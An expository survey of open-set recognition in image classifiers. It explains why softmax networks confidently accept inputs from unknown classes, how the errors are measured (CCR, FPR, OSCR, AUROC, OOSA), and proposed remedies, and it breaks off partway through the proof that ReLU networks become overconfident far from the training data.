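# Why softmax classifiers accept unknown inputs, and how far background-class training and the objectosphere loss correct it

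## What open-set recognition asks for and how false acceptance is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, then test it on new pictures of the same classes. For handwritten digits, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, put the accuracy above 99%, but that figure comes from a test in which every input is a digit. The network has no output for anything else, so it labels even a handwritten letter as one of the ten digits, as Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*.

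Open-set recognition requires a classifier to identify inputs from the classes it was trained on and reject inputs from any other class. A classifier trained on digits, for example, should name each digit correctly and reject letters as unknown. If it labels a letter as "5", the error is a false acceptance. A rule strict enough to reject most letters will usually reject some digits too, so a count of false acceptances means little without a count of the digits accepted.

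### From picture to decision

The bulk of the network turns an input *x* into a deep feature, written F(x). This is a list of numbers: two of them in a toy network built for plotting, a thousand or more in a working one. For each class, the last layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. The total is the class's logit, $l_c(x)$. Softmax then converts the logits into scores:

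$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}$$

The softmax scores are all positive and add up to 1. For instance, logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes become scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax score. The loss is 0.07 when that score is 0.936 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

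An engineer gives such a network a reject option by picking a threshold θ. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule, which returns the top class if the input's score is at least θ and "unknown" otherwise. The score is often the largest softmax score. The maximum logit score uses the largest logit instead, and other rules compute a score from F(x). A rejection rule that works on a network without retraining it is called a post-processing method.

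### Known, negative and unknown classes

Only a minority of the inputs a system should reject are available in advance. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) therefore divides all possible classes into three groups. The known classes are the ones the network learns to name. The negative classes are ones it should reject and for which the engineer has training examples. The unknown classes are all the others, which appear only at test time. In one of the paper's experiments, the ten digits are known, Latin letters are negative and Devanagari characters are unknown.

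The literature often calls negative classes "known unknowns" and unknown classes "unknown unknowns". Palechor and colleagues found "known unknowns" more confusing than helpful and proposed "negative" instead. A test has to keep the two groups separate, because new images of negative classes show only whether a network learned to reject the classes it was trained to reject. Testing whether it also rejects classes absent from training requires images of unknown classes. Bisgin and colleagues report that most methods that do well on negative classes do poorly on unknown ones.

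Teaching a network more classes still leaves infinitely many unknown ones, because the list of known classes is always finite. The best-known image recognition contest uses 1,000 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, while the dictionary from which ImageNet draws its class names has more than 100,000. Vision-language models match a picture against whatever list of class names the user types in, but Miller (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that lengthening the list makes them worse at both naming known classes and rejecting unknown ones.

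### Where the problem comes from

Reject options are older than the term "open-set". In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) reported that their zip code reader had a 1% error rate when it rejected about 9% of the digits. The rejected inputs were themselves digits, so the option guarded against misreading rather than against foreign symbols. Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990) wrote *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* for a US Postal Service conference. According to Dhamija and colleagues, Matan's group observed that softmax can raise the score of a class whose logit shows very little response, and added a constant extra logit to stand for "none of the above".

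The formal problem dates from 2013, when Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, drew a line between classification and recognition. Classification assumes a given set of classes to tell apart. Recognition assumes a few classes of interest inside a much larger space of things the system cannot name: a biologist may care about one species of fish, and the camera will record everything else in the water. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

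$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

A digit classifier with ten training classes and ten target classes, tested on the ten digits plus 26 letters, gives an openness of 34%. Without the letters, openness is zero. The formula counts classes but does not measure how similar they look, which later experiments showed to matter a great deal.

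Scheirer and colleagues' more lasting idea was open space risk, the share of the positively labelled region that lies far from known examples. A classifier that splits the input space with a plane, as the support vector machines of the time did, labels everything on one side "dog", including regions arbitrarily far from any dog in the training data. They defined open-set recognition as the search for a function that minimises the sum of open space risk and the ordinary error on training data. Under this definition, a classifier has to limit how far each class's region extends, as well as separate the classes.

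Bendale and Boult (2015) studied open-set recognition in deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. Thresholding the softmax score assumes that an input from outside the training classes will score low for every class. They found that this held for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. In their examples, a network classified a picture of rocks as "baseball" and a different kind of fish as "hammerhead". Other researchers had already constructed "fooling" images, meaningless to a human viewer, that networks classified with high confidence. Bendale and Boult argued that a threshold rejects uncertain predictions, which is not the same as rejecting unknown classes. Thresholding helped somewhat in their experiments, but they called it a relatively weak tool.

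### The neighbouring task of out-of-distribution detection

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes these two problems as the largest branches of research on detecting test inputs that differ from the training data. Out-of-distribution detection only decides whether an input is in or out of distribution. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) stress in *COSTARR* that the task does not include naming the class of an input that passes.

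The two tasks also differ in which inputs count as unfamiliar. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues give the example of their own system, which has to recognise familiar objects in snow and fog. If the training pictures show clear weather, a car in fog is out of distribution, but the right answer is still "car". An out-of-distribution detector placed in front of the classifier would reject it. Even a detector that responds only to new classes needs a threshold, and the engineer still has to measure how well the classifier does on the inputs that pass. Open-set tests usually divide the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, so that differences in style or image quality are less likely to reveal which pictures are unknown.

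### Counting the errors

Three kinds of mistake are possible, and Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, list them plainly. A system can accept an unknown input, reject a known one, or accept a known one under the wrong label. Two rates cover all three. The correct classification rate (CCR) is

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known test inputs with the right top class and a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all known test inputs}}$$

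and the false positive rate (FPR) is

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown test inputs with a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all unknown test inputs}}$$

False rejections and wrong labels both lower the CCR. False acceptances raise the FPR, no matter which known label the input receives. Replacing the unknown test inputs with negative ones measures how well the classifier rejects negative classes.

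Take five digits and four letters, with invented scores:

| Input | Label given | Score |
|---|---|---|
| digit 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| letter O | 0 | 0.97 |
| digit 7 | 7 | 0.95 |
| digit 5 | 6 (wrong) | 0.92 |
| letter Z | 2 | 0.85 |
| digit 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| letter A | 4 | 0.60 |
| digit 8 | 8 | 0.55 |
| letter K | 4 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.70 the system accepts four digits and reads three of them correctly, so the CCR is 3/5. It also accepts the O and the Z, so the FPR is 2/4. Moving the threshold gives the other pairs:

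| Threshold | CCR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Plotting CCR against FPR for every threshold gives the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. Dhamija and colleagues adapted it from a curve used in face recognition, where a system has to identify people on a list and ignore everyone else. At the right-hand end, where the system accepts everything, the CCR equals ordinary accuracy on the known classes. The left-hand end shows how much of that accuracy remains when the system accepts few unknown inputs. In the example, a threshold high enough to reject the letter O also rejects three of the four digits that the network classifies correctly.

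The OSCR curve depends only on the order of the scores. Dhamija and colleagues show the advantage of this by comparing it with an older plot of accuracy against confidence. When they squared every softmax score of one method, the order of the inputs did not change, but the method looked better on the older plot, while its OSCR curve stayed the same. Because each rate on the OSCR curve has its own denominator, adding more unknown images to a test does not by itself shift the curve, whereas it would shift an accuracy computed over known and unknown inputs together.

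The curve doesn't show differences between classes, because CCR is an average over all known inputs. Palechor and colleagues concede that a system might always get one class right and another never. *GHOST* (2025) reports that per-class accuracy does vary greatly as a system rejects more unknown inputs, so a respectable average can include a few classes that the system has almost stopped recognising.

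### What a false positive rate of 1% means

An FPR of 1% sounds strict. Whether it is depends on the traffic. Suppose a digit reader scans documents containing 1,000 digits and 100,000 other marks, and runs at a CCR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. It reads 950 digits correctly and turns 1,000 other marks into digits. More than half of its output is wrong. In general, the number of false acceptances for each correct answer is

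$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{CCR}} \times \frac{\text{number of unknown inputs}}{\text{number of known inputs}}$$

and to bring false acceptances down to 50 in this example the FPR would have to be 0.05%. Lopsided traffic of this sort is normal in object detection, where one part of the system proposes regions of a picture and a classifier then labels them. A large proportion of the proposed regions contain no object of interest.

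For this reason, researchers often draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale, which gives the step from 1% to 0.1% as much room as the step from 100% to 10%. When two systems are tested on different numbers of unknown inputs, Dhamija and colleagues suggest plotting the raw count of false positives instead. The smallest nonzero FPR that a test can measure depends on how many unknown images it contains. With 4,500 images, one false acceptance gives an FPR of about 0.02%.

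Researchers disagree about how low the false positive rate (FPR) needs to be. Palechor and colleagues care most about low rates where a person has to check each accepted input, since every false positive then adds work, and less in automated systems with low security needs. Cruz and colleagues argue that most applications are not security-sensitive and don't need very low rates. The formula above suggests that the ratio of unknown to known inputs also matters, so a harmless application with a hundred unknown inputs to every known one needs a low FPR as well.

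### Why a single number can mislead

Many papers summarise rejection with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve resembles the OSCR curve, except that its vertical axis counts every accepted known input, whether or not it is classified correctly. The area equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. In the example, the digit scores higher than the letter in 13 of the 20 digit-letter pairs, so the AUROC is 0.65. If the network had misclassified all five digits but their scores had stayed the same, the CCR would be zero at every threshold and the AUROC would still be 0.65.

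Authors usually report accuracy on the known classes alongside AUROC, which fixes part of this problem. But AUROC still gives equal weight to every part of the FPR axis, so the region below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the score. Bisgin and colleagues tested a network trained on 116 dog classes, using 166 non-animal classes as unknowns. The maximum logit score has an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.920 for OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's post-processing method. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, OpenMax has a CCR of 0.279 and the maximum logit score 0.142. OpenMax still leads at 1%, by 0.554 to 0.503. By an FPR of 10%, the maximum logit score is ahead, and its AUROC is higher because it leads over most of the axis.

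Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" using the measure for open-set work, arguing that it evaluates only out-of-distribution detection. Van den Bergh and colleagues, whose team includes Bisgin and all three of Bisgin's co-authors, are milder. They keep it for the narrower purpose of showing how well a score separates known from unknown inputs, which seems the sensible use.

The area under the OSCR curve, unlike AUROC, takes into account whether known inputs are classified correctly, but it still averages performance across thresholds. Rounding can also cut the curve short. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, a logit that exceeds each of nine others by 20 gives a softmax score of exactly 1. When many unknown inputs get that score, no threshold can separate them, so the system must either accept them all or reject every input, and the curve stops before the FPR reaches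 zero. Palechor and colleagues found this in a network with standard training, tested on a mixed set of animals, plants and objects. No usable threshold brought the FPR down to 1%, which means that more than 80 of the 8,200 unknown test images scored exactly 1.

At that point, even the choice between ≥ and > matters. The formulas in Dhamija and colleagues' paper count an unknown input when its score is at least θ but a known input only when its score exceeds θ, so at θ = 1 they count unknown inputs that score 1 but not known ones. Later papers use the same sign for both. The logits have not collapsed to a single value in this way, and in the tables of Bisgin and colleagues the maximum logit score does reach an FPR of 0.1% on that same mixed set, with a CCR of 0.084.

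If one curve goes no lower than an FPR of 2% and another reaches 0.01%, their areas cover different ranges of FPR. Software can fill the gap with zeros, a flat line or a slope, and each choice gives a different area. Bisgin and colleagues refuse to compute the area for this reason, and complain that papers report a single "OSCR" number without explaining how they obtained it. Papers still use the area, however. *SmoothOperator* (2026) defines OSCR as the area and also reports the CCR at an FPR of 5%, while van den Bergh and colleagues make the area one of their two main measures. For a curve that stops at 2%, the gap can change the area by at most 0.02. This is often a smaller problem than the fact that systems with very different behaviour at low FPR can have nearly the same area.

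Dhamija and colleagues found the same thing with precision-recall curves, another common summary, using results from an advertising contest. Two algorithms had equal areas under their curves, but one could not reach a precision above 0.5 at any setting.

### The threshold nobody has

A table entry such as "CCR at an FPR of 1%" avoids the averaging and may be useful to an engineer. But it describes the best setting in hindsight, because the experimenter needs the scores of the unknown test inputs to find the threshold at which 1% of them pass. Cruz and colleagues object that a deployed system has no such scores, because inputs from unknown classes are by definition the ones nobody collected beforehand.

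The threshold can instead be set from known inputs alone. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying transmitters by their signals, distinguishes two thresholds. For comparing methods, it sets one on the known test data so that 90% of those inputs pass. It sets the other on separate validation data, as a working system would have to. This second threshold roughly controls how many known inputs the system accepts, provided conditions do not change, but it does not limit how many unknown inputs are accepted.

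Cruz and colleagues propose operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) as an alternative. They start from a weighted average,

$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha \cdot \text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (1 - \text{FPR}(\theta))$$

in which α sets the weight of known inputs, by default their share of all test inputs. They compute it on known validation images together with a surrogate set, a collection of images from other classes that stands in for the unknown ones. The threshold with the highest value goes unchanged to the test, where the system meets unknown images from different sources, and the accuracy it reaches there is the OOSA. An earlier proposal for judging open-set measures had asked that a good measure be insensitive to the threshold. Cruz and colleagues ask for the opposite, that it should hand the engineer a threshold to use.

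Choosing the threshold in advance can change how methods rank. On photographs of places, with a large pre-trained network, a rule that compares each input with stored training features had a higher AUROC than the plain softmax score (0.85 against 0.83). When both methods used a threshold chosen in advance, softmax scored slightly higher (0.754 against 0.745).

But the result depends on the surrogate set. When Cruz and colleagues chose the threshold on easy unknown images and tested on ones that closely resemble the known classes, their method, PostMax, scored 0.634 against 0.673 for plain softmax, although its AUROC on the same test was higher (0.77 against 0.73). The result also depends on the ratio of known to unknown images. With 10,000 known and 50,000 unknown images, the sizes in one of their test pairings, a system that rejects every input would score 0.83 under the default weighting.

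Researchers have not agreed on whether to use OOSA. Rabinowitz and colleagues, several of whom helped devise it, use it as their main measure, and van den Bergh and colleagues use it alongside the area under the OSCR curve. *SmoothOperator* does not use OOSA, because it requires a surrogate set, which often has to come from another dataset.

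## Why cross-entropy training gives unknown inputs high scores

After ordinary training, many unknown inputs score at least as high as known ones, so no threshold fully separates the two. This is partly because softmax has no output for "none of these". Cross-entropy training also sets no target for inputs outside the training data, and it keeps raising scores long after the predicted labels are correct. Finally, unknown inputs often share features with known classes.

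### Scores that have to sum to one

When the known classes are the ten digits, the ten softmax scores of any input, even a picture of a shoe, add up to 1, so the largest is at least 0.1. The closest a network can come to "none of these" is ten equal scores, but that is also the right output for a digit so smudged that it could be any of the ten.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant *k* to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^k$, and the factor cancels:

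$$\frac{e^{l_c+k}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}+k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{l_c}}{e^k \sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}}} = S_c$$

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same top score, 0.936, as logits of −96, −99 and −100. This is why Matan's group saw classes win with almost no support. Their constant extra logit makes the scores depend on the size of the other logits too. With a fourth logit fixed at 0, the highest score among the original three classes is 0.92 in the first case and practically zero in the second.

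The cross-entropy loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits either. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved that when an idealised network reaches the minimum of the loss, the biases, which are constants the last layer adds to the logits, can take any value as long as they are all equal. The maximum logit score is still useful in practice because engineers start training from small weights and penalise large ones, which keeps the last layer's weights centred near zero.

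### What cross-entropy estimates

Suppose the training data contain many nearly identical marks, 70% of them labelled "1" and 30% labelled "7". The average loss on these marks is $-0.7 \log S_1 - 0.3 \log S_7$, which is lowest when the scores are 0.7 and 0.3. In general, training moves the scores towards the share of each class among training examples that look like the input. Since all those examples come from known classes, the softmax score estimates the probability of a class given that the input is known. An open-set system needs a different probability:

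$$P(c \mid x) = P(c \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

Softmax estimates only the first factor, the probability of each class given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. A mark that would certainly be a 7 if it were a digit has an ideal score of 1 for "7", even if 99 out of 100 such marks are letters. The training loss does not penalize a network for giving it that score.

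The loss is also a sum over training examples, so it constrains the network's scores only on those examples. Two networks that give identical scores on every training digit have the same loss, even if their scores on letters are completely different.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has a feature separating cats from dogs. Their measurements support Bendale and Boult's distinction between uncertain predictions and unknown classes. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are naturally ambiguous. They got less confident predictions than other ImageNet photographs, and confidence scores separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many unknown inputs, meanwhile, are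 not ambiguous. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones on average, whether the score came from softmax or directly from the logits.

More training data from the known classes does not stop a classifier from accepting unknown inputs. Li and colleagues tried a Bayesian method, which also estimates how uncertain the network's weights are, on a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, that uncertainty shrank and the method became worse at rejecting unknown inputs. The extra images determined more precisely how to tell the three classes apart, but did not reduce the number of unknown classes.

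### Why the scores drift towards 1

Take an example with logits of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, whose correct class is the first. The network already classifies it correctly. Multiplying all three logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged but has a large effect on the scores and the loss:

| Multiplier | Logits | Top softmax score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.066 |
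| 50 | 25, 10, 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 |

So a network can lower its loss on correctly classified examples without classifying more accurately. Ignoring the bias, a logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the deep feature, and the cosine of the angle between them. Larger weights and longer features therefore scale the logits, as the multiplier in the table does.

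Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so raising the correct class's score always reduces it further. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies the simplest case, a linear classifier whose training examples can be separated perfectly by a flat boundary. In this case, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow towards infinity, and training keeps reducing it even after every training example is classified correctly. In networks used in practice, a penalty on large weights and the end of training stop this growth, usually well after the scores are close to 1.

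Growing logits are a problem because unknown inputs have them too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked the length of the logit vector while they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The length grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. In one pair of examples, the trained network gave both the known and the unknown image a score of 1.0.

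Wei and colleagues then removed the multiplier during training by dividing each logit vector by its length before computing the loss, so that only the vector's direction could lower the loss. For the same kind of pair, the known image now scored 0.66 and the unknown one 0.14. With thresholds that accept 95% of known images, the false positive rate on house numbers fell from 50.3% to 8.0%, and the average over six unknown datasets fell from 49.5% to 15.7%.

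The change helped less on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The average FPR fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, but for photographs of places it only fell from 81.1% to 80.2%. Growing logits seem to explain much of the failure with ten easily separated classes, but less of it with a hundred.

### Unknown inputs in known regions

One known class often has a clearly larger logit than the others on an unknown input, and a high multiplier widens that gap, which raises the class's softmax score. A high multiplier has little effect when the logits are all about equal, since multiplying equal numbers by the same factor leaves them equal.

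Dhamija and colleagues showed this with LeNet++, a small network whose deep feature has only two numbers, so each input can be plotted as a point. They trained it with plain softmax on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and plotted the test images, which form a separate lobe for each digit, pointing away from the origin. When they fed in Devanagari characters, many of the points fell on top of these lobes. Most of the characters also had a high softmax score for some digit, and a threshold strict enough to reject nearly all of them would reject most of the digits as well.

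Average entropy shows the same pattern. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread across the classes. It is zero when one class has all of the score and, in natural logarithms, 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. The digits had an average entropy of 0.015. The Devanagari characters averaged 0.318, about the entropy of a 0.9 to 0.1 split between two digits.

The deep features differed more clearly, with an average length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for characters, though both groups varied widely. Softmax hides most of that difference. In the table above, shrinking the logits of the example with a multiplier of 50 to a third of their size still leaves a top score of 0.992.

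Van den Bergh and colleagues treat shorter features for unknown inputs as usual, but Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that this pattern does not hold for every network.

The two-dimensional features of LeNet++ probably exaggerate the problem. Ten evenly spaced directions in a plane are 36 degrees apart, so every feature vector lies within 18 degrees of some digit's direction, and an unknown input can get nearly equal logits only if its feature vector is close to the origin. In a space of a thousand dimensions, a feature vector can also be nearly at right angles to all ten directions, which makes the logits almost equal.

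Larger networks still show the overlap. Li and colleagues trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A network can tell cats from trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' deep features largely overlapped with the cats'. A rejection rule based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

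They also measured how much of the error any rule of this kind could avoid. For networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the deep features of known and unknown images, using labels that no deployed system would have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Van den Bergh and colleagues note that no post-processing method can tell a known input from an unknown one when their features coincide.

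The overlap is worst for unknown classes that resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the high confidence that such classes receive the "familiarity trap". Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, also blame overconfidence on overlapping classes. They made small random changes to a trained network's weights and measured how much its predictions changed. This measure separated known from unknown inputs well when the classes did not overlap but poorly when they did. None of their three datasets contains images, so the result is weak evidence about photographs, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to vision.

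### Missing familiar features and unseen new ones

A network might give an unknown input a low score because it detects something new in the image, or only because it fails to find the features it usually finds. According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, the maximum logit score works mainly because familiar features are absent, and hardly at all because new features are present.

Each number in the deep feature acts as a detector for some pattern, and the logit for "dog" is a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. A picture of an unfamiliar animal activates fewer of the detectors that count in favour of any known class, so its largest logit is lower. If the animal has a trunk but the network has no trunk detector, the trunk adds nothing to the sum.

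The researchers first tested the hypothesis by counting active features. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a fixed level, and images of the other four classes activated about six. For a second experiment, they used photographs that came with outlines of the objects in them, and trained a network on eight kinds of object while holding back seven others. They blurred the object in each photograph to find which features depended on it, and then worked out why unknown images had lower logits than known ones. In the image with the lowest score, weaker responses from features that detect the object and favour the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3.

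The same features explain the false acceptances. The unknown images with the highest scores activated these features more strongly than the average known image did.

Three predictions followed, and the experiments bore out all of them:

- **A rule that weighs features class by class should beat one that weighs them all alike.** On the CIFAR-10 split, the maximum logit score had an AUROC of 0.883, against 0.597 for a distance-based rule.
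- **Hiding a known object should make it look unknown.** Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- **Training on more classes should create more useful detectors.** With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 further classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Neither the known nor the unknown test classes were among the 80.

The blurring test is the weakest of the three because almost any explanation of the maximum logit score predicts a lower score for a badly blurred image of a dog. The analysis of individual features is more convincing because it identifies what causes the drop.

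If the hypothesis is right, the classifier will accept a photograph of a dog beside an unfamiliar animal as "dog", because the dog supplies all the familiar features. It may also reject a known object half hidden behind a fence, because too few familiar features are visible.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) adds evidence of novelty to an ordinary score based on familiar features. It uses a type of network whose computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map, which shows which parts of the image the network used. Whatever the map leaves unexplained counts as evidence of novelty. On difficult tests, the combined score missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than the best earlier method. The average gain was smaller, with AUROC rising from 0.938 to 0.953 across eight datasets. The improvement indicates that the images contain usable evidence of novelty that a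 score based on familiar features leaves out.

According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, other information reaches the deep feature but is lost in the last layer because small weights suppress it. They compared 40 known images of one ImageNet class with the unknown images that a large network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones. Because the unknown images were selected for their high scores, they were the hardest to reject, but a threshold on the logit would still accept many of them.

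### Scenery as a false cue

A familiar feature can come from the background rather than the object. Fish usually appear in water and cars on roads, so a network can lower its training loss by learning the water and the road. In a photo of an unknown sea creature, the water then supplies much of the evidence for "fish".

In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs from COCO, which come with exact outlines of the objects. They used 12 known and 6 unknown classes and rejected inputs by their softmax score. A network trained on the original photographs had 80.1% accuracy on known classes and an AUROC of 0.672. When the researchers cut out the known test objects and placed them, unchanged, in front of unrelated scenery, accuracy fell to 69.3% and the AUROC to 0.590.

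They then trained a second network on objects with shuffled scenery. On original photographs, its accuracy was somewhat lower, at 76.4%, and its AUROC slightly higher, at 0.695. AUROC rose much more, from 0.749 to 0.856, when the unknown images came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The largest gain, from 0.590 to 0.836, came when the known objects had shuffled scenery and the unknown images were untouched, but it is harder to interpret because a network trained on cut-and-paste pictures may have learned to recognise the pasted edges.

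Most datasets have no object outlines, so the BackMix method estimates them from the network's own activations. It masks the region of one image that matters most for the label and pastes a square of what remains onto another image, which keeps its label. On CIFAR-10 this raised the AUROC of plain softmax from 0.677 to 0.913. That baseline looks low, because the familiarity hypothesis paper reports 0.878 for plain softmax with six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown. Adding BackMix to two stronger methods raised their AUROC by between 0.003 and 0.049 across five benchmarks. Scenery does mislead classifiers, but removing it as a cue leaves much of the problem unsolved.

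### Why softmax confidence often works anyway

The softmax score is nonetheless useful for rejecting unknown inputs. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) observed that it reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common tests, where random guessing would give 0.5. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Pearce and colleagues found two reasons why the score does so well despite having no built-in means of recognising unfamiliar inputs.

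The geometry of the last layer can help a softmax classifier reject unknown inputs. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length that point as far away from each other as possible, which leaves a large region between them where no class scores much higher than the others. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three of the MNIST digits, with the last layer's weights either frozen in various arrangements or left free to learn. All the networks classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only those with evenly spaced or freely learned weights were good at rejecting pictures of clothing.

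The other cause is that a deep network filters out whatever does not help tell its training classes apart. An unrelated picture contains few of the patterns that pass this filter, and rarely in the usual combinations, so its deep feature vector tends to be short and to point between the classes. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest scores looked like noisy digits.

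As the familiarity hypothesis describes, the absence of familiar features is an indirect sign of an unknown input. This sign is often reliable for pictures that have little in common with the training data.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why the score sometimes fails. They trained a standard network on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as unknown inputs. Softmax entropy achieved an average AUROC of 0.884, where 1 is perfect. To estimate what caused the shortfall, they compared softmax entropy with a method that models the clusters formed by the training features and rejects inputs whose features fall outside them.

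| Cause of failure | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax scores so close to 1 that they cannot be ranked | 0.000 |
| High scores outside the training clusters, and ambiguous known inputs | 0.042 |
| Unknown features inside the training clusters | 0.074 |

The last figure includes any error in the cluster model, so it may be too high. It also ranges from 0.005 for a network trained on MNIST to 0.175 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

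The first row shows zero, yet Wei and colleagues got large gains from controlling the length of the logits. Pearce and colleagues divided the logits by ten after training, which spreads out scores crowded near 1 but doesn't change the deep features. Wei and colleagues changed the loss, so their network learned different features, which probably account for more of the improvement than the smaller logits do.

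Networks pretrained on ImageNet did far better in the same kind of test, with an average AUROC of 0.995. But the unknown inputs came from unrelated datasets, so a flower classifier, for instance, had to reject satellite images. When the unknown classes are closer to the known ones, the features of the two still overlap, even in very large networks. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on internet-scale data, using unknown classes close to those of ImageNet, and attributed more than 0.05 of lost AUROC to features that their linear classifier could not separate.

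Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unknown input, and they make no claim about images altered to fool a network. They also exclude inputs with pixel values multiplied far beyond the normal range. Other researchers have proved that a common type of network can have confidence arbitrarily close to 1 on such inputs.

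## Why confidence rises far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying an input by a large enough number drives one of its softmax scores towards 1. The result holds for almost any ReLU network, a very common type. The input does not have to resemble a known class, so the result applies to random noise as well as to pictures.

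### A network made of flat pieces

The proof concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and applies the ReLU to each result. For a given input, each hidden unit is therefore either on and passes its value along, or off and returns zero.

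While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. Each logit is then an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There are only finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each one the logits are

$$l(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix *V* has one row per class. The regions have flat sides and are convex: a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual pooling operations preserve this structure. Some of the regions extend to infinity, and the network applies the same affine function however far out the input lies.

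### The proof

Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves along a ray away from the origin. If no region's matrix *V* has two identical rows, then for almost every *x* there is a class *k* with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} S_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The ray eventually stays in a single region. Each region is convex, so it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave it and later return. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

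In that last region, the logit of class *k* is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of *V*. This is a straight line in α with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Let *m* be the class with the steepest slope. Its softmax score is

$$S_m(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{-\alpha \langle v_m - v_k,\, x\rangle + a_k - a_m}}$$

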